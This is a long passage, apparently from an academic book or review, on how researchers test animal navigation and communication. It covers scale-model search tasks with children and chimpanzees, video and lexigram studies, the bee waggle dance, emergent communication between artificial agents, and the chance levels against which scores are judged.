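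According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most investigators say an animal has a map only if it represents at least several locations in a single coordinate system, from which it can compute a path between any two. The paper treats a collection of fixed points and vectors without a common frame as an intermediate case. But vectors that all start at the nest do share a frame. *The internal maps of insects* accepts that insects have geometric information of this kind, and argues that the question is whether they can use it as a map, for instance to plan a route. That seems the right question, and it is easier to test than whether a map exists inside the bee.

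A recent review, *Navigating space and the developing mind*, objects to equating shortcuts with cognitive maps. O'Keefe and Nadel had cited wolves that take shortcuts, split up and regroup beyond howling range, and return to their pups from any direction. The review argues that Tolman's shortcut experiments did not strictly prove that rats have maps, though it grants that they inspired much good work, including the search that led to place cells (neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot).

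Taking the long way round also doesn't show that an animal lacks a map, since it may choose that route because it knows it is safe. Blodgett's rats similarly knew their maze before they had any reason to show it. Miller cites work on chimpanzees and elephants, which travel flexibly in the core of their ranges, where they spend most of their time, but keep to fixed routes near the edges. Someone who watched them only at the edges would conclude that they had no map.

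A detour test could distinguish an animal that only subtracts vectors from one that represents a fuller layout. From two stored vectors, an animal can work out that the second feeder lies 500 m to the north-west, but not that a long fence stands in between. Suppose the animal has come across both ends of the fence, on separate trips, but has never walked from one feeder to the other. If it only subtracts vectors, it will walk up to the fence and then look for a way round. If it has a layout that includes the fence, it can head for the nearer end before the fence comes into sight. The experimenter would have to make sure that nothing visible marks that end, and test each animal only once, because after one trip the detour is a known route.

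## Testing whether an agent can use a map, scale model or picture

Researchers can only infer an internal map from an animal's movements, but they can build an external map, such as a scale model, and test whether the animal can use it. To use the model, the animal has to treat it as standing for a larger space and match a location in one to the corresponding location in the other.

Suppose a squirrel watches someone push a bead under one of four thimbles on a tray, and a nut lies under the matching flowerpot in the next room. The squirrel has to remember the thimble, treat the tray as a guide to the room, work out which pot corresponds to the thimble, and go there rather than to the pot that had food last time. A wrong choice could result from failure at any of these steps, so a good test needs a way to distinguish them.

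### Children and the model room

The developmental psychologist Judy DeLoache introduced the standard version of the task in 1987. An experimenter shows a child a furnished room and a small model of it, and points out how each piece of miniature furniture matches a real one. While the child watches, she hides a tiny toy dog in the model and says she will hide a big dog in the same place in the room. The child then looks for the big dog in the room. Afterwards the child looks for the tiny dog in the model, which shows whether the child still remembers where it was hidden.

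Sharon and DeLoache (2003), in *The role of perseveration in children's symbolic understanding and skill*, pooled results from 129 children aged about two and a half. The children's first search was correct on 23% of trials in the room and 83% in the model. Three-year-olds typically get 75–85% in the room and 85–95% in the model. The younger children therefore remember the hiding place well enough, but seldom use that memory to search the room. They also search eagerly, so they don't lack motivation.

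DeLoache's explanation is that a child has to think of the model in two ways at once, as an object and as a stand-in for the room, which she calls dual representation. Very young children find the first way much easier. *Mindful of Symbols*, in Scientific American, reports that toddlers in the laboratory tried to sit on the model's tiny chair. If DeLoache is right, making the model less interesting as an object should help, and DeLoache (2000), in *Dual Representation and Young Children's Use of Scale Models*, reports that placing it behind a window did help. Children who fail with the model can also find the toy when the experimenter shows them the hiding place in a photograph, which holds little interest as an object. Greater resemblance does not always make the task easier. DeLoache and Sharon, in *Symbols and Similarity*, found that children of this age did worse when the two spaces looked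 identical.

In a 1997 experiment, *The Credible Shrinking Room*, DeLoache and two colleagues convinced children of two and a half that a machine had shrunk the room. These children believed the model was the room itself, so they would expect a toy hidden behind the big chair to be behind the little one. They did better than children who had to treat the model as a stand-in for the room. Both versions require a child to remember a place and find the corresponding one, so the result suggests that the main difficulty is understanding that the model stands for the room.

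Habit does not seem to explain the younger children's failures, although after the first trial, 47% of their first searches in the room were at the place where they had last found the toy. Like babies who make the A-not-B error, they might have known where the toy was but been unable to resist searching the old place. Sharon and DeLoache point out that such children should do well on the first trial, when there is no old place, and should often correct themselves after a wrong search. The younger children were right on only 29% of first trials, and they corrected themselves after just 8% of their errors in the room, compared with 43% of their few errors in the model.

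Sharon and DeLoache then ran the task with eight more children and left each hiding place visibly empty after its trial, for instance by turning a basket on its side. Returns to the previous place fell to 25%, but the children still found the toy on only 31% of trials. They mostly went to other wrong places. The experiment is small, but it agrees with the larger set of results. Habit probably explains little of the younger children's difficulty.

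### The same task with chimpanzees

In 1983 David and Ann Premack reported that young chimpanzees had failed to connect a model with a familiar room, but their report left out important details of the procedure. *Scale-Model Comprehension by Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Kuhlmeier, Boysen and Mukobi, 1999) followed DeLoache's method much more closely. The study began with two chimpanzees at Ohio State University, a 15-year-old female, Sheba, and a nine-year-old male, Bobby.

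The room measured about three metres by five and held a cabinet, an artificial tree, a blue plastic tub and a foam chair. A one-seventh scale model of the room stood in the hallway outside. While the chimpanzee watched, the experimenter hid a miniature soda can at one of the four places in the model. She then went into the room alone and hid a real can in the matching place. She came back and stayed in the hallway while the chimpanzee searched, so that she could not give the answer away by looking at the hiding place. The chimpanzee then returned to the model and pointed to where the experimenter had hidden the miniature can.

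Sheba went straight to the can in 7 of 8 trials, whereas guessing would have succeeded in about 2. Bobby did no better than chance in the room, although he could show the experimenter the right place in the model. On all but one trial he looked under the blue tub first, and if the can was not there, he searched the rest of the room clockwise. His failure makes it unlikely that Sheba found the can by smell, since he could have done the same.

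Bobby's scores look like those of a child of two and a half, but photographs did not help him. In three versions of the test, the experimenter pointed to the hiding place in one of four photographs of the furniture, showed a single photograph, or pointed to a spot in a panoramic view of the whole room. Sheba was right in 5, 5 and 6 of 8 trials, respectively. Bobby failed all three versions and got none right with the panorama. He should have done better with photographs if his problem had been that the model was too interesting as an object.

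Kuhlmeier and colleagues next built a model of an outdoor enclosure and tested seven chimpanzees, including Sheba and Bobby, for 20 trials each. The hiding places were a tyre, a barrel, a teeter-totter shaped like an alligator and a sandbox shaped like a crab. Sarah found the juice on her first search 13 times, and Sheba and Darrell 11 times each, compared with the five expected from guessing. The other four did not beat chance, and all tended to search the tyre first. Bobby started there on 18 of the 20 trials.

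The juice was at the tyre in a quarter of the trials, so a chimpanzee that always starts there scores exactly what guessing would be expected to give. The order of an animal's searches can reveal more. Abby, one of the four that failed, also began at the tyre on 16 trials. But when her first search was wrong, her second was right 12 times out of 14, whereas guessing among the three remaining places would be expected to give fewer than five. She evidently knew something about where the juice was, though her official score did not show it. Sharon and DeLoache's children hardly ever corrected themselves in this way.

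In a further test, the experimenters rearranged the toys before every trial, in both the model and the enclosure. Abby now succeeded on her first search in 5 of 8 trials, as did Sheba and Sarah. The four males, including Darrell, who had passed the first outdoor test, mostly began in the same corner as before, regardless of which toy was there.

### When a wrong search costs nothing

A chimpanzee that ignored the scale model still got the juice every time, because it could keep searching until it found the bottle. This took only a few seconds longer than going straight to the right place. In *The Effect of Response Contingencies on Scale Model Task Performance by Chimpanzees*, Kuhlmeier and Boysen (2001) timed a sample of searches and found that going straight there took about 4 seconds, while finding the bottle at the fourth place took about 12. Searching the places in turn may be a good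 strategy for an animal that finds the model hard to use.

Kuhlmeier and Boysen therefore penalized mistakes. They hid an empty bottle in the enclosure, and a chimpanzee could trade it for a full one only if it found the bottle on its first search. All seven chimpanzees had 32 training trials under this rule, repeating a trial whenever they searched in the wrong place. They then had 12 test trials without repeats, with four new objects as hiding places.

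Six of the seven passed the test. Bobby was right 10 times out of 12, Darrell and Kermit nine times each, and Digger, Sarah and Sheba six times each. Abby was right only twice, and Kuhlmeier and Boysen could not explain why. The three best scores came from males that had done badly before, so Bobby's earlier failures did not show that he couldn't use a model.

It is less clear whether Bobby understood the model from the start or learned to use it during the training. Kuhlmeier and Boysen favour the first explanation because the animals improved quickly. In their first eight training trials each, the seven chimpanzees were right 26 times out of 56, compared with about 14 expected from guessing. But Bobby was right in only three of his eight, so the group's early success is weak evidence about him. The test used new objects, so he had not merely learned which miniature went with which toy.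 He could still have learned during training to look for whatever resembled the object the experimenter had touched.

When Kuhlmeier and Boysen later hid a full bottle again and let the animals search freely, five of the seven still passed. The males did not immediately go back to searching place by place, as they might have done if they had used the model only because mistakes were penalized. However, three of them began to do so in the second half of the eight trials. An animal can apparently have both strategies and switch between them. Penalizing mistakes can also backfire. When Digger got no juice, he charged about and threw the hiding places around the enclosure. He found the bottle in only 3 of 8 trials under the strict rule and in none when he could search freely.

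The same question applies to the children. In DeLoache's task, the experimenter gives a child who searches wrongly more and more explicit hints until the child finds the toy, so a child who searches carelessly at first still finds it. Kuhlmeier and Boysen suggested trying their strict rule on children. It might raise the younger children's scores somewhat, but they failed to correct themselves, so a jump like Bobby's seems unlikely.

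### Matching objects or reading a layout

An ape can pass most of these tests without attending to the layout. If the experimenter hides the miniature bottle in the little crab, the ape can look for the big crab, wherever it stands. The ape still has to use one object as a guide to another, but this is more like matching pictures than reading a map.

To find out what the chimpanzees were using, Kuhlmeier and Boysen (2002), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Recognize Spatial and Object Correspondences Between a Scale Model*, tested the same seven animals after removing some of the similarities between the model and the enclosure. Each animal had eight trials in each condition and, as before, earned juice only if its first search was correct. When position did not match, for example, the blue lid might be at the front left of the model and the back left of the enclosure. Guessing would give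 about 14 correct searches out of the 56 in each condition.

| What matched between model and enclosure | Correct first searches, all animals | Chimpanzees above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | 37 of 56 | 5 of 7 |
| Position and shape | 35 of 56 | 5 of 7 |
| Position and colour | 33 of 56 | 5 of 7 |
| Position only | 28 of 56 | 2 of 7 |

A year earlier, the same chimpanzees had all scored at chance in the first three conditions, when they could search until they found the juice. They had more experience by 2002, so the new rule may not explain all of the improvement, but the earlier scores had clearly understated their ability considerably.

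The colour-and-shape condition shows that matching objects is enough to succeed. The next two conditions are harder to interpret, because a chimpanzee could ignore position and match whichever feature remained. Kuhlmeier and Boysen think this unlikely, since the animals often got the first trial right when the condition changed. But an animal that always went to the object most like the one in the model would also adapt immediately, provided that no other object in the enclosure was a closer match than the correct one.

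The position-only condition is therefore the important one, because the hiding places were four identical red tubs and only their arrangement could guide the search. Darrell and Kermit chose correctly in 6 of 8 trials, and the other five chimpanzees did so in 2 to 4. As a group, the chimpanzees still performed above chance. Three-year-old children also do worse when all the hiding places look alike, so the difficulty is not unique to apes.

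Even Darrell and Kermit may not have used the whole layout. If the model faces the same way as the enclosure, an animal needs to remember only something like "far right". A tester could check this by turning the model halfway round. Measure positions from the centre of each space, as the animal sees them, and let m be the bottle's position in the one-seventh-scale model. The matching place in the enclosure is

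7m when the model is aligned, and −7m when it is turned halfway round.

Suppose the model is turned 180 degrees, and the bottle in it is 20 cm to the right of the centre and 30 cm farther from the animal than the centre is. The real bottle is then 1.4 m to the left of the enclosure's centre and 2.1 m nearer the animal. An animal that copies "far right" goes to the opposite corner. Both the model and the enclosure would need a landmark, such as a post at one end, because four identical tubs in a rectangle would otherwise look the same after the turn. The tester should never hide anything at the post.

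### Finding a place seen on television

Emil Menzel had earlier carried chimpanzees round their enclosure to watch food being hidden. In 1978, he, David Premack and Guy Woodruff tested whether young chimpanzees could use a television picture as a map. The chimpanzees watched a person hide on closed-circuit television, then went to look for the person, and were able to use the picture to guide their search. Menzel, Premack and Woodruff called this map reading, but that description seems too generous.

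To find a person it has seen hiding on a television screen, a chimpanzee must connect a picture with a real place, but its success is weak evidence that it can read a layout. If the screen shows a familiar place, the chimpanzee will see the same trees and bushes when it gets there. It only has to recognise the bush the person crouched behind and go to it, without knowing where that bush is relative to anything else. It may even treat the screen as a window. On a map, many places may have the same symbol, and the reader can tell them apart only by their relations to one another.

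An agent can also match a picture to an object by using only a small part of the picture. Leighty, Menzel and Fragaszy (2008), in *How young children and chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) perceive objects*, gave children and adult chimpanzees search tasks that went from flat images to real objects. Three-year-olds followed a rule based on local features of the image, while four-year-olds and the chimpanzees used more information about the object.

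Xu, Tomonaga and Adachi (2024), in *Chimpanzees utilize video as reference in a spatiotemporally distant search*, raise a similar objection to earlier video studies. A chimpanzee may learn by trial and error to choose whatever looks like the thing on the screen. In their first two experiments, five chimpanzees watched live video of an experimenter putting food into one of two containers, then chose between the real containers about three seconds later. As a group they did better than chance even with identical white cups that differed only in being on the left or right. But they did worse with these than with a red and a green cup, so position again seems to have been the harder cue.

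In the third experiment, the chimpanzees watched the video in one room and took about a minute to reach the cups in another. They had one trial a day, 16 in all. Ayumu chose correctly 13 times and Cleo 12 times, while the other three did not beat chance. Those three also failed when they watched the hiding in person, not on video, before changing rooms, so their difficulty was probably not with video.

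Xu and colleagues argue that the two successful chimpanzees, Ayumu and Cleo, must have connected an event in one room with a choice in the next, and they found no sign that either improved over the 16 trials. That rules out learning within the last experiment, but not before it. The cups were again red and green, and each chimpanzee had already had 180 video trials in which correct choices earned food, including 36 with a red and a green cup. Ayumu and Cleo could have already learned the rule "choose the colour that the food went into". They would still have had to remember the colour for a minute, but would not have needed to know where the cup had been. With two identical cups in the second room, the colour rule would be useless, and a chimpanzee could succeed only by matching the cup's position on the screen to a position in the room.

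## Testing what an agent can tell another through signals

In the tests with scale models and video, a person made the guide and the animal had to use it. Animals also guide one another by pointing, calling or dancing. Suppose a caged squirrel sees a nut go under one of the four flowerpots, and a second squirrel, which saw nothing, is free to search. If the second squirrel finds the nut more often than it would by guessing, and could have learned its location only from the caged squirrel, then the caged squirrel must have kept some record of where the nut went.

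The free squirrel's choice gives researchers a second way to infer what the caged one remembers. They can also block the signal with a partition. If the free squirrel still finds the nut, it is using smell or some other cue. They can fake a signal by playing back a call recorded when the nut was under another pot. Or they can move the nut while the caged squirrel isn't looking. Its mistaken signal should then send the free squirrel to the old pot.

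A signal may still require less memory than it seems to. The caged squirrel might stare at the right pot the whole time, much as Hunter's dogs kept their bodies pointed at the exit, and the other squirrel might follow its gaze. Keeping the caged squirrel away from the scene for a long delay rules this out.

### Panzee's reports of hidden food

The best-known test with such a delay involved a chimpanzee named Panzee. She came to a laboratory in Georgia within two weeks of her birth and grew up among people who used speech and lexigrams with her. *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Beran and Heimbauer, 2015) reports that at age 12 she could identify over 100 lexigrams or photographs. In the study's yearly vocabulary tests, a computer showed her four possible answers on a screen that the experimenter could not see. Separate tests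 like these are important because an ape that doesn't know the symbol for kiwi cannot name a hidden kiwi, even if it remembers the fruit well.

Charles Menzel published the hidden-object experiment in 1999. (He is not the Emil Menzel who studied chimpanzees in their enclosure, nor the Randolf Menzel who studies bees.) Schwartz and Evans describe the procedure in *Episodic Memory in Primates* (2001). As Panzee watched, an experimenter hid foods and other objects just beyond the fence of her outdoor enclosure, then left. Panzee went indoors before she could get at them. Her caretakers did not know what the experimenter had hidden, where or when. They noted which lexigrams she used and how she gestured.

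Panzee got the caretakers' attention, touched the lexigram for the hidden item and pointed outdoors, even when they arrived up to 16 hours after it was hidden. The caretakers did not know the answer, so they could not have given it away as Clever Hans's questioners did.

She might have asked for her favourite foods anyway, so Menzel compared her requests with those in control periods. She was far more likely to use an item's lexigram while that item was hidden. The comparison is most informative for things an ape seldom requests. If an ape names grapes on 90% of days when grapes are hidden and on 30% of other days, naming them favours memory by only 3 to 1. If it names a balloon on 90% of days when one is hidden but on only 1% of other days, naming it favours memory by 90 to 1.

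Panzee had a working vocabulary of about 120 lexigrams, so Schwartz and Evans consider her choice close to free recall, in which the test does not present the answer. *The Relationship between Event-Based Prospective Memory and Ongoing Task Performance in Chimpanzees* describes a token test in which Panzee chose one of two foods to eat and an experimenter sealed the other in an opaque container. She later turned over lexigram tokens in the yard until she found the one for the sealed food, then brought it back to exchange. She had to remember to look for the token, but then had only to recognise the right symbol.

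It is less clear how precisely she reported locations. Schwartz and Evans say that she "possibly" showed the location, by pointing in its general direction. Lewis et al. (2018) say she recalled every hiding place very accurately and knew which item was in each. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* objects that Menzel did not test how her memory was structured. An ape might remember that a kiwi is outside and that something is behind the oak without connecting the two. To test this, an experimenter could hide a kiwi behind one tree and a ball behind another, and have an uninformed caretaker ask for the ball.

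Other tests target one kind of information at a time. In *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools*, Perdue, Evans and Beran (2018) describe an earlier experiment in which language-trained chimpanzees got the food in a container only if they named the food correctly, so remembering where it was would not have been enough. Schwartz and Evans also report a pilot study in which the bonobo Panbanisha correctly answered six of eight questions about who had taken what, and where, up to a day earlier, though eight questions are too few to support much of a conclusion.

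A gorilla in a study by Schwartz and colleagues had to pick one of five cards to show what food he had received and one of three to show who had given it to him. He did well both five minutes and 24 hours later, and was more likely to get the food right when he also got the person right. Schwartz and Evans take this to mean that he remembered food and person together as one event. But he would show the same correlation if he paid more attention on some days than on others.

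### Guiding someone to the place

A caged ape also has to direct somebody to the food to get it. In *Chimpanzees modify intentional gestures to coordinate a search for hidden food* (Roberts, Vick and colleagues, 2014), Panzee and a male named Sherman each guided an experimenter who did not know where the food was. The experimenter repeatedly pointed towards possible places in the woodland and watched how the chimpanzee reacted. Each chimpanzee had six trials, with the food 3 to 26 metres away. Eleven of the 12 searches succeeded, and the other ended within a metre of the food.

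The experimenter pointed the wrong way in about three quarters of the turns, so much of the success came from the chimpanzee's corrections, as in the children's game where a searcher hears only "hot" or "cold". Ten reliable yes-or-no answers can in principle pick out one place among 1,024, and a search took about 40 turns on average. The experimenter's success therefore doesn't show that any single gesture gave the exact location. But the chimpanzee could not have given useful feedback without knowing roughly where the food was.

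Both chimpanzees shook their hands and bobbed more when the experimenter was within four metres of the food. Panzee also pointed more when the experimenter pointed in the wrong direction, raised her hand when the experimenter pointed too near, and lowered it when the experimenter pointed far enough or too far. Each of these differences had a P value of 0.031. With six trials, this is the lowest value the test can produce, 2 × (1/2)⁶, so every trial went the same way. However, the hand-raising result comes from just one animal.

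Roberts and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees adjust their gestures to what the other person understands. But Panzee could have responded to the direction of the experimenter's arm without representing what the experimenter understood. This is the same behaviour-rule objection that applies to the food-competition experiments. Either way, she had to compare the arm's direction with a place she remembered. An experimenter new to the task succeeded in five of six trials, so the method does not require someone who has learned to read these two apes.

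Sayers and Menzel (2012), in *Memory and foraging theory*, tried to predict the order in which chimpanzees would direct people to several hidden foods. An ape that leads people first to the food worth most for the effort has to remember something about each food, not just that there are good places to search. Experimenters must place the foods so that the best is not always the nearest, because otherwise the order will show little about what the ape remembers.

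### Pointing to something that is gone

An ape's pointing is harder to interpret when the thing it wants is no longer there. In 2009 Ulf Liszkowski and colleagues reported that 12-month-old infants pointed to an empty place where a desirable object usually was, but chimpanzees did not. They concluded that infants, unlike chimpanzees, can communicate about absent things.

However, the object had only moved to a container under the table, at the experimenter's feet. *Apes Communicate about Absent and Displaced Objects* (Lyn, Russell and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the chimpanzees pointed to where the food was. They pointed to the middle of the table area, above the food, an average of 9.2 times in this condition and 2.0 times when the food was elsewhere. If this is right, the chimpanzees failed because they had followed the food more closely than the infants. But the experimenter was also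 sitting in the middle, so the chimpanzees may have been pointing at the experimenter.

Lyn and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by testing nine chimpanzees and four language-trained bonobos. The experimenter sat between a closed cooler that held food and a transparent container. In four demonstrations, the experimenter took a piece of food from the cooler, put it in the container, then gave it to the ape. In the eight "displaced" trials, the experimenter began to do the same but put the food back and closed the cooler. In the eight "truly absent" trials, a second experimenter carried all the food out of the room.

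Ten of the 13 apes pointed to the empty container in at least one displaced trial without first pointing to the experimenter or elsewhere, and nine did so in a truly absent trial. They met the standard Liszkowski's group had used to credit infants with referring to absent things. This is better evidence that the standard is too low than that the apes were referring to absent food. Food had always passed through the container on its way to the ape, so an ape might point there out of habit or to ask the experimenter to put something in it.

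The chimpanzees pointed to the cooler more often when it held the food than when someone had taken the food out of the room, and in the second case they were more likely to make no gesture. Lyn and colleagues consider this lack of gesturing perhaps the strongest evidence that the chimpanzees understood the food was unavailable. But the experimenter left the cooler open in those trials, so a chimpanzee could see that it was empty and didn't need to remember that someone had taken the food away. Closing the lid in both conditions would solve this problem.

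The bonobos gestured in every trial and pointed to the cooler about equally often in both conditions. Lyn and colleagues suggest that the bonobos had learned from their caregivers that people would often bring food back on request. A bonobo that had learned this might point to the cooler even if it knew the food was gone. Since all the bonobos and none of the chimpanzees had grown up with symbols, the experiment cannot separate the effects of species from those of upbringing.

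### Pointing for a partner who does not know

A signaller may also represent what its partner has seen. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three bonobos, including Kanzi. One person hid a treat under one of several cups while the bonobo watched. A second person, the bonobo's partner, could either see where the treat was hidden or had their view blocked. The partner then asked where the treat was and gave the bonobo a chance to point.

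The bonobos pointed sooner and more often when the partner had not seen the treat being hidden. A bonobo that only wanted the treat, or pointed at whatever cup held food, would have had no reason to treat the two conditions differently. The pointing therefore indicates that the bonobos kept track of both where the treat was and whether the partner had been able to see it being hidden. They might have represented the second as "there was something between him and the cups" rather than "he doesn't know". Results from three animals in one unusual group are also weak evidence of how common the ability is.

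An ape may also have a reason not to tell what it knows. Lyn and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which Woodruff and Premack found that chimpanzees showed a person where food was, but developed misleading signals for someone who had proved untrustworthy. The chimpanzees may have learned to do this from losing the food, without any concept of deception. But a tester who treated every wrong signal as a failure of memory would have badly underestimated what they remembered.

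### How bees signal direction and distance

Honeybees signal places that a recruit may never have visited. A successful forager returns to the hive and runs forward on the vertical comb while waggling her body, circles back, and repeats the run. Karl von Frisch, the Austrian zoologist who deciphered the dance in the 1940s, found that the run encodes the way to the food:

angle of the run from straight up = direction of the food − direction of the sun,

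duration of the run ≈ distance to the food / 1 km, in seconds.

The second relation is only approximate, and the rate varies between landscapes and kinds of bee. Suppose the food is 400 m east of the hive and the sun is due south. The food is then 90 degrees to the left of the sun, so the dancer runs horizontally to the left for about 0.4 seconds. Once the sun has moved 40 degrees west, she has to run 130 degrees to the left of straight up to signal the same place.

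A bee following a dance in the dark hive has to work out the angle of the waggle run and relate it to the sun outside. Hadjitofi and Webb (2024), in *Dynamic antennal positioning allows honeybee followers to decode the dance*, found that the position of a follower's antennae varies with her angle to the dancer. She might combine this with her sense of gravity to find the direction. Any error in the angle would take her to one side of the food, which is one reason to follow several runs before leaving.

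Observers can read the dance too, so they can compare what a forager signals with where she has been. Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues did this in 2000 by making foragers fly through a short, narrow tunnel with patterned walls. The pattern moved past the bees' eyes much faster than the ground does in open country. After a few metres of tunnel, the bees danced as if they had flown roughly 200 m. Harald Esch and colleagues reported in 2001 that recruits that had never entered the tunnel searched at the exaggerated distance, so the dance had passed on the dancers' mistaken estimate.

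A bee that dances inaccurately may still remember exactly how to get back to the food, though. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Social signal learning of the waggle dance in honey bees*, raised colonies in which young bees had no experienced dancers to follow. These bees' first dances were less accurate. Their directions improved with practice, but they kept signalling distances that were too long.

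### Do recruits use the dance?

A bee's dance can contain directions to food without other bees following them. In the 1960s, Adrian Wenner and Patrick Wells argued that recruited bees found food by smell. A forager brings the scent of the flowers into the hive, so recruits might search for that scent and ignore the dance. Counting the bees that reached the food could not settle the question, because the scent and the dance led to the same place.

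James Gould separated them in 1975. Bees that see a bright lamp in the hive treat it as the sun and measure the dance angle from it instead of from straight up. Gould painted over the three small, simple eyes on top of the dancers' heads, which made them less sensitive to light. The painted dancers still danced relative to gravity, while unpainted recruits read the same dances relative to the lamp. The recruits mostly flew to feeding stations in the wrong direction, and Gould could change that direction by moving the lamp. In the 1980s and 1990s, Axel Michelsen and colleagues replaced the dancer with a mechanical bee. Recruits searched in the direction of its dance, though it attracted far fewer of them than a live dancer.

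Even if recruits use the dance, they could treat it either as a flying instruction, such as "400 m due east", or as identifying a place on a map they already have. Both lead to the same flight from the hive but to different flights from anywhere else. Suppose an experimenter catches a recruit as she leaves the hive and releases her 300 m to the north.

| What guides the recruit | Released 300 m north of the hive | Dance faked to signal another place |
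|---|---|---|
| Scent of the food | searches for the scent | searches for the scent |
| Flying instruction | flies 400 m due east and ends 300 m north of the food | flies to the false place |
| Place on a map | flies 500 m, 36.9 degrees south of east | flies to the false place, unless she judges it implausible |

Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005), in *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, used harmonic radar to track bees recruited to a feeder about 200 m from the hive. Recruits that left from the hive flew more or less straight to the right area, though few found the feeder itself. Those released elsewhere flew about the right distance in the direction the dance indicated, which took them to the wrong place. The feeder's scent could hardly have led them there. The result confirms that the dance carries usable directions and shows that recruits at first follow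 it as an instruction to fly a certain distance in a certain direction.

A recruit might still have a map but not consult it at the start. This idea was behind a test that Gould made famous in the 1980s, in which he trained foragers to visit a boat on a lake. The foragers danced normally for the boat, but few recruits came, whereas food on the shore attracted many. Gould suggested that the recruits located the signalled place on an internal map, realised that it was in the water, and rejected it.

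Wray, Klein and colleagues (2008), in *Honeybees do not reject dances for 'implausible' locations*, repeated the comparison with tighter controls and found that bees responded to dances for food on a lake much as they did to dances for food on land. The lake is a poor test of whether bees have a map, whichever result it gives. Gould's recruits may have set out and turned back, or failed to find the boat, for other reasons, such as open water giving them little visible movement by which to judge distance. And bees that respond to a dance for the lake may know where the lake is without believing that food cannot be there.

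Later radar studies tracked recruits after they finished the flight the dance prescribed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, released recruits at unexpected sites. The bees flew as the dance directed, then searched, and their searches tended towards the food's true location. In the example, a recruit that had flown 400 m east and found nothing would search more to the south than to the north. The instruction alone doesn't explain this. She seems to have worked out where the food was relative to the hive, and then where she was herself.

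Recruits know the area from their own flights, so they might also head towards the hive or a landmark that happens to lie in the same direction as the food. The most useful comparison is between recruits that followed dances for different places and were then released at the same spot. An attraction to the hive or to a row of trees should affect them all alike, but if they are using a map, they should fly in different directions.

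Randolf Menzel's group had already found signs of such an ability in 2011. They studied bees that knew one feeder from experience and had followed a dance for another. Some flew to one of the two places and then crossed directly to the other. If a bee's own feeder is at a and the dance signals b, the crossing from her feeder to the danced place is b − a. The experiments with walking bumblebees did not test this subtraction. Here, the bee learned one vector from experience and the other from another bee's dance. The crossings are better evidence than the lake test that bees put danced and remembered places into a common frame, though bees could make them without a map of roads, fences and trees.

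### Signals between artificial agents

Bees often follow a dance without acting on its directions. In 2008 Christoph Grüter and colleagues reported that bees which already knew a feeder with the same scent as the dancer's food usually went back to their own feeder after following her dance, even though the dance contained the location of her food. Researchers who study artificial agents need to be especially careful to distinguish what a signal contains from what the receiver does with it, because the agents invent their signals during training and nobody knows beforehand what the signals mean.

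In a typical experiment, one neural network sees a target and sends a symbol, and another has to choose the target from several options. Both get a reward if the choice is correct. The symbols mean nothing at first, but the agents may learn to use them consistently.

Researchers speak of *positive signalling* if the message varies with what the sender observed or is about to do, and of *positive listening* if the message changes what the receiver does. Mutual information can measure both. For signalling, it is I(O, M), where O is the sender's observation and M its message. For listening, the experimenter chooses the messages at random and calculates

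I(M, A) = H(A) − H(A|M),

where A is the receiver's action. The experimenter has to choose the messages because sender and receiver may otherwise respond to the same surroundings. Two agents that both see a red light might send "3" and turn left every time, even if neither pays any attention to the other.

Suppose a sender sees whether a nut is on the left or the right, with equal probability, and uses a different symbol for each. Its messages carry one bit about the nut's location. If a receiver always goes left, its action doesn't depend on the message, so listening is zero. If it goes left 90% of the time after one symbol and 30% after the other, it goes left 60% of the time overall. The entropy of its action, H(A), is then 0.971 bits, and the entropy given the message, H(A|M), is 0.675 bits, so listening is about 0.3 bits.

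Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found agents that passed the signalling test but failed the listening test. In simple games, each agent sent a message and then chose an action. The messages predicted the sender's own action, so the agents seemed to be announcing their plans, but the messages had almost no effect on what the other agent did. Lowe and colleagues explained that the same internal layers of the network produced both message and action, so the message ended up containing information about the action.

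Agents can also pass both tests without communicating what the researcher has in mind. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) trained agents to tell each other which photograph was the target. The trained agents did almost as well with images of random noise. They didn't need to represent dogs or chairs, because low-level visual differences were enough to pick out the target. As with the bonobos and their partner's view, the rival explanation concerns what the message is about.

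Agents can score high on positive signalling and positive listening because they were trained to. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) added training incentives for both, and the agents learned to communicate in tasks where they otherwise struggled. After such training, high scores are weak evidence that the messages are useful, so researchers also have to check whether the agents do worse at the task when the messages are blocked or shuffled.

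More recent experiments design the task so that only a particular kind of content will help. *Speaking Your Language* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could refer to spatial relations, such as one object being to the left of another. The sender had to identify an object by its position relative to others, and the agents reached more than 90% accuracy. The researchers then looked for parts of messages that regularly occurred with particular relations, and found that some messages combined reusable parts while others worked only as a whole. One could test a translation of these messages as Gould tested the dance, by composing a message that no sender has produced and seeing whether the receiver picks the object that the message should describe.

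All these measures work best when sender and receiver have the same interests. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), robots that could emit light evolved while competing for food. At first their light revealed the food's location, because they gathered there. Over the generations they evolved to emit less light near the food. The light always carried some information about the food, but an observer who measured only the signal would have seen that information fall to a low level while the robots continued to find the food.

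## Deciding what the scores show

Few animals choose correctly on every trial. Kanzi pointed to the cup that should still have held pretend juice in 34 of 50 trials, and the chimpanzee Sheba went straight to the soda can in 7 of her 8 trials with the scale model. Before asking what either ape represented, a researcher must work out how often an ape that knew nothing would have done as well.

### How likely a score is by luck

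An agent that chooses at random among n options is right with probability c = 1/n, the chance level. The probability that it gets at least k of N trials right is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(N, j) cʲ (1 − c)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = N,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways of picking which j of the N trials are the correct ones.

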